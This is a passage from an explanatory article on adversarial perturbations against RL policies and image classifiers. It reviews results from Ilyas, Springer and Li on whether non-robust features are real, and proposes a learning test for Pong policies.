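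Chen and colleagues drew noise from both kinds of budget. These are the losses in discounted return for ordinary PPO agents. The attack is the strongest of three.

| | Clean | Noise, uniform 0.2 | Attack, uniform 0.2 | Noise, per-variable, β = 40 | Attack, per-variable, β = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 269.2 | 5.5 | 198.5 | 0.8 | 21.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 421.5 | 99.7 | 399.2 | 4.8 | 34.2 |
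| Walker | 278.5 | 11.4 | 205.3 | 1.3 | 105.6 |

On HalfCheetah, uniform noise caused a quarter of the loss that the attack did. With per-variable budgets, noise did almost nothing on any robot. But attacks were also much weaker under these budgets, so the table doesn't show that they separate attack from noise any better. On Walker, a uniform budget of 0.1 gave a similar result, with a loss of 0.8 under noise and 139.0 under attack.

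The loss can also exceed the limit β. Walker lost 105.6 with a limit of 40, and the loss stayed within the limit in 77% of the 48 settings that Chen and colleagues tested. Discounted return gives little weight to late failures, because with γ = 0.99 a reward at step 500 counts for less than 1% of one at the start. One group of Hopper agents trained to resist attacks lost only 12% of its discounted return under PA-AD at β = 40, but its total reward per episode fell from 3,203 to 1,198.

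### Learning from the perturbations alone

The interventions so far test whether one trained policy uses a feature. A different question is whether the patterns in a perturbation help with the task at all, and Ilyas and colleagues found a way to test this for image classifiers. Mouton and colleagues later applied it to medical images. The steps are:

1. Take an ordinary trained classifier and choose a wrong target class for each training image.
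2. Add a small perturbation that makes the classifier choose the target.
3. Label the altered image with the target, so that a picture of a dog may carry the label "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
5. Test the new network on clean images with their true labels.

The training labels look wrong to a person. The new network should still recognise real cats better than by guessing if the perturbations contain patterns that real cat pictures share, but not if they exploited only accidents of the first network.

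In one version the target is random, so the visible content of an image doesn't predict its label. In a stricter version every image in a class gets the same target, so that every dog, for example, is labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible dog would then classify clean images of dogs as cats, so any success in classifying clean images correctly has to come from the perturbations.

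| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Even in the stricter version, the networks did far better than the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10, so many of the perturbations contained patterns that help to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the fixed-target data. The designs that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the first network's adversarial examples, which links the learning test to transfer between networks. Networks trained on Nakkiran's perturbations, which don't transfer, didn't learn to classify clean images well, and those trained on Crawford and colleagues' non-transferring perturbations learned little either.

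### Are these real features?

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, repeated the test and got weaker results on CIFAR-10, with 46.8% accuracy for random targets and 21.9% for fixed ones. They also tested the new networks on images rebuilt to keep only the features of an adversarially trained classifier. If non-robust features were unrelated to robust ones, networks that had learned only non-robust features should have failed on these images. With random targets, the networks reached 21% to 23% on most of the rebuilt CIFAR-10 sets. With fixed targets, they reached only 11% to 14%, barely above guessing, but 22% to 24% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, about twice the guessing rate.

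Springer and colleagues conclude that some non-robust features respond to small parts of patterns that people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. Similarly, a faint texture that misleads a Pong policy might contain a fragment of what the policy uses to detect the ball, even if a person sees no ball in it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a pattern can predict labels without being useful more widely. They built image sets that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and trained networks on them in four ways: ordinary training with labels, matching two altered versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images.

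For the worst of the four methods, this ratio was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones on CIFAR-10, and 0.134 and 0.672 on Tiny-ImageNet. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts that work for one way of learning. Their adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the architecture was the same.

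This limits the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but doesn't refute it. They define a feature as useful if it predicts the labels, and the original test shows that these features do. Training a network to fill in hidden patches doesn't particularly favor keeping a faint pattern that is mainly useful for predicting a label. The narrower definition seems right for an agent that has one task. The objection still suggests a further transfer test, because a perturbation might work on every policy that learned Pong from rewards yet fail on one whose image layers learned to predict missing parts of the screen.

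### A learning test for policies

Nobody appears to have published this test for a reinforcement learning policy. Imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy recorded actions, is a direct way to run it. The experimenter records frames from a good Pong policy, chooses a random target move for each frame, and computes a perturbation that makes the policy choose that move. The experimenter then trains a new network to predict the target moves from the perturbed frames, and has it play Pong without perturbations.

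If the new network plays better than chance, the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in clean frames and help choose good moves. In the stricter version, the target is "down" when the policy would go up, and "up" when it would go down. A network that learned from the visible ball would move the paddle the wrong way and lose nearly every point.

The test needs at least three controls:

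- A network trained on the same frames and target moves, but with matched noise in place of the perturbations. With random targets, it should play no better than chance.
- A network trained on perturbations computed for an untrained policy, to show how much comes from the network's design.
- A network trained on clean frames with the policy's real moves, to show how well imitation can work with this amount of data.

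The new network should have a different design from the original policy, so that it can't succeed just by copying the old one's quirks. The experimenter should also keep the frames where the attack fails. An attack succeeds more easily when the target is already the policy's second choice, so if only the successes were kept, the target move would still be correlated with the visible frame. A network could then learn something about good play without using the perturbations.

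Choosing what to measure is harder for a policy than for a classifier. A network that picks the right move 60% of the time might still lose every game of Pong, because a few wrong moves are enough to miss the ball. The experimenter should first measure how often the network's moves match the original policy's on clean frames from new episodes, and then measure the return. High agreement with a low return would mean that the perturbations contain patterns that predict the policy's moves, but not well enough to play the game.
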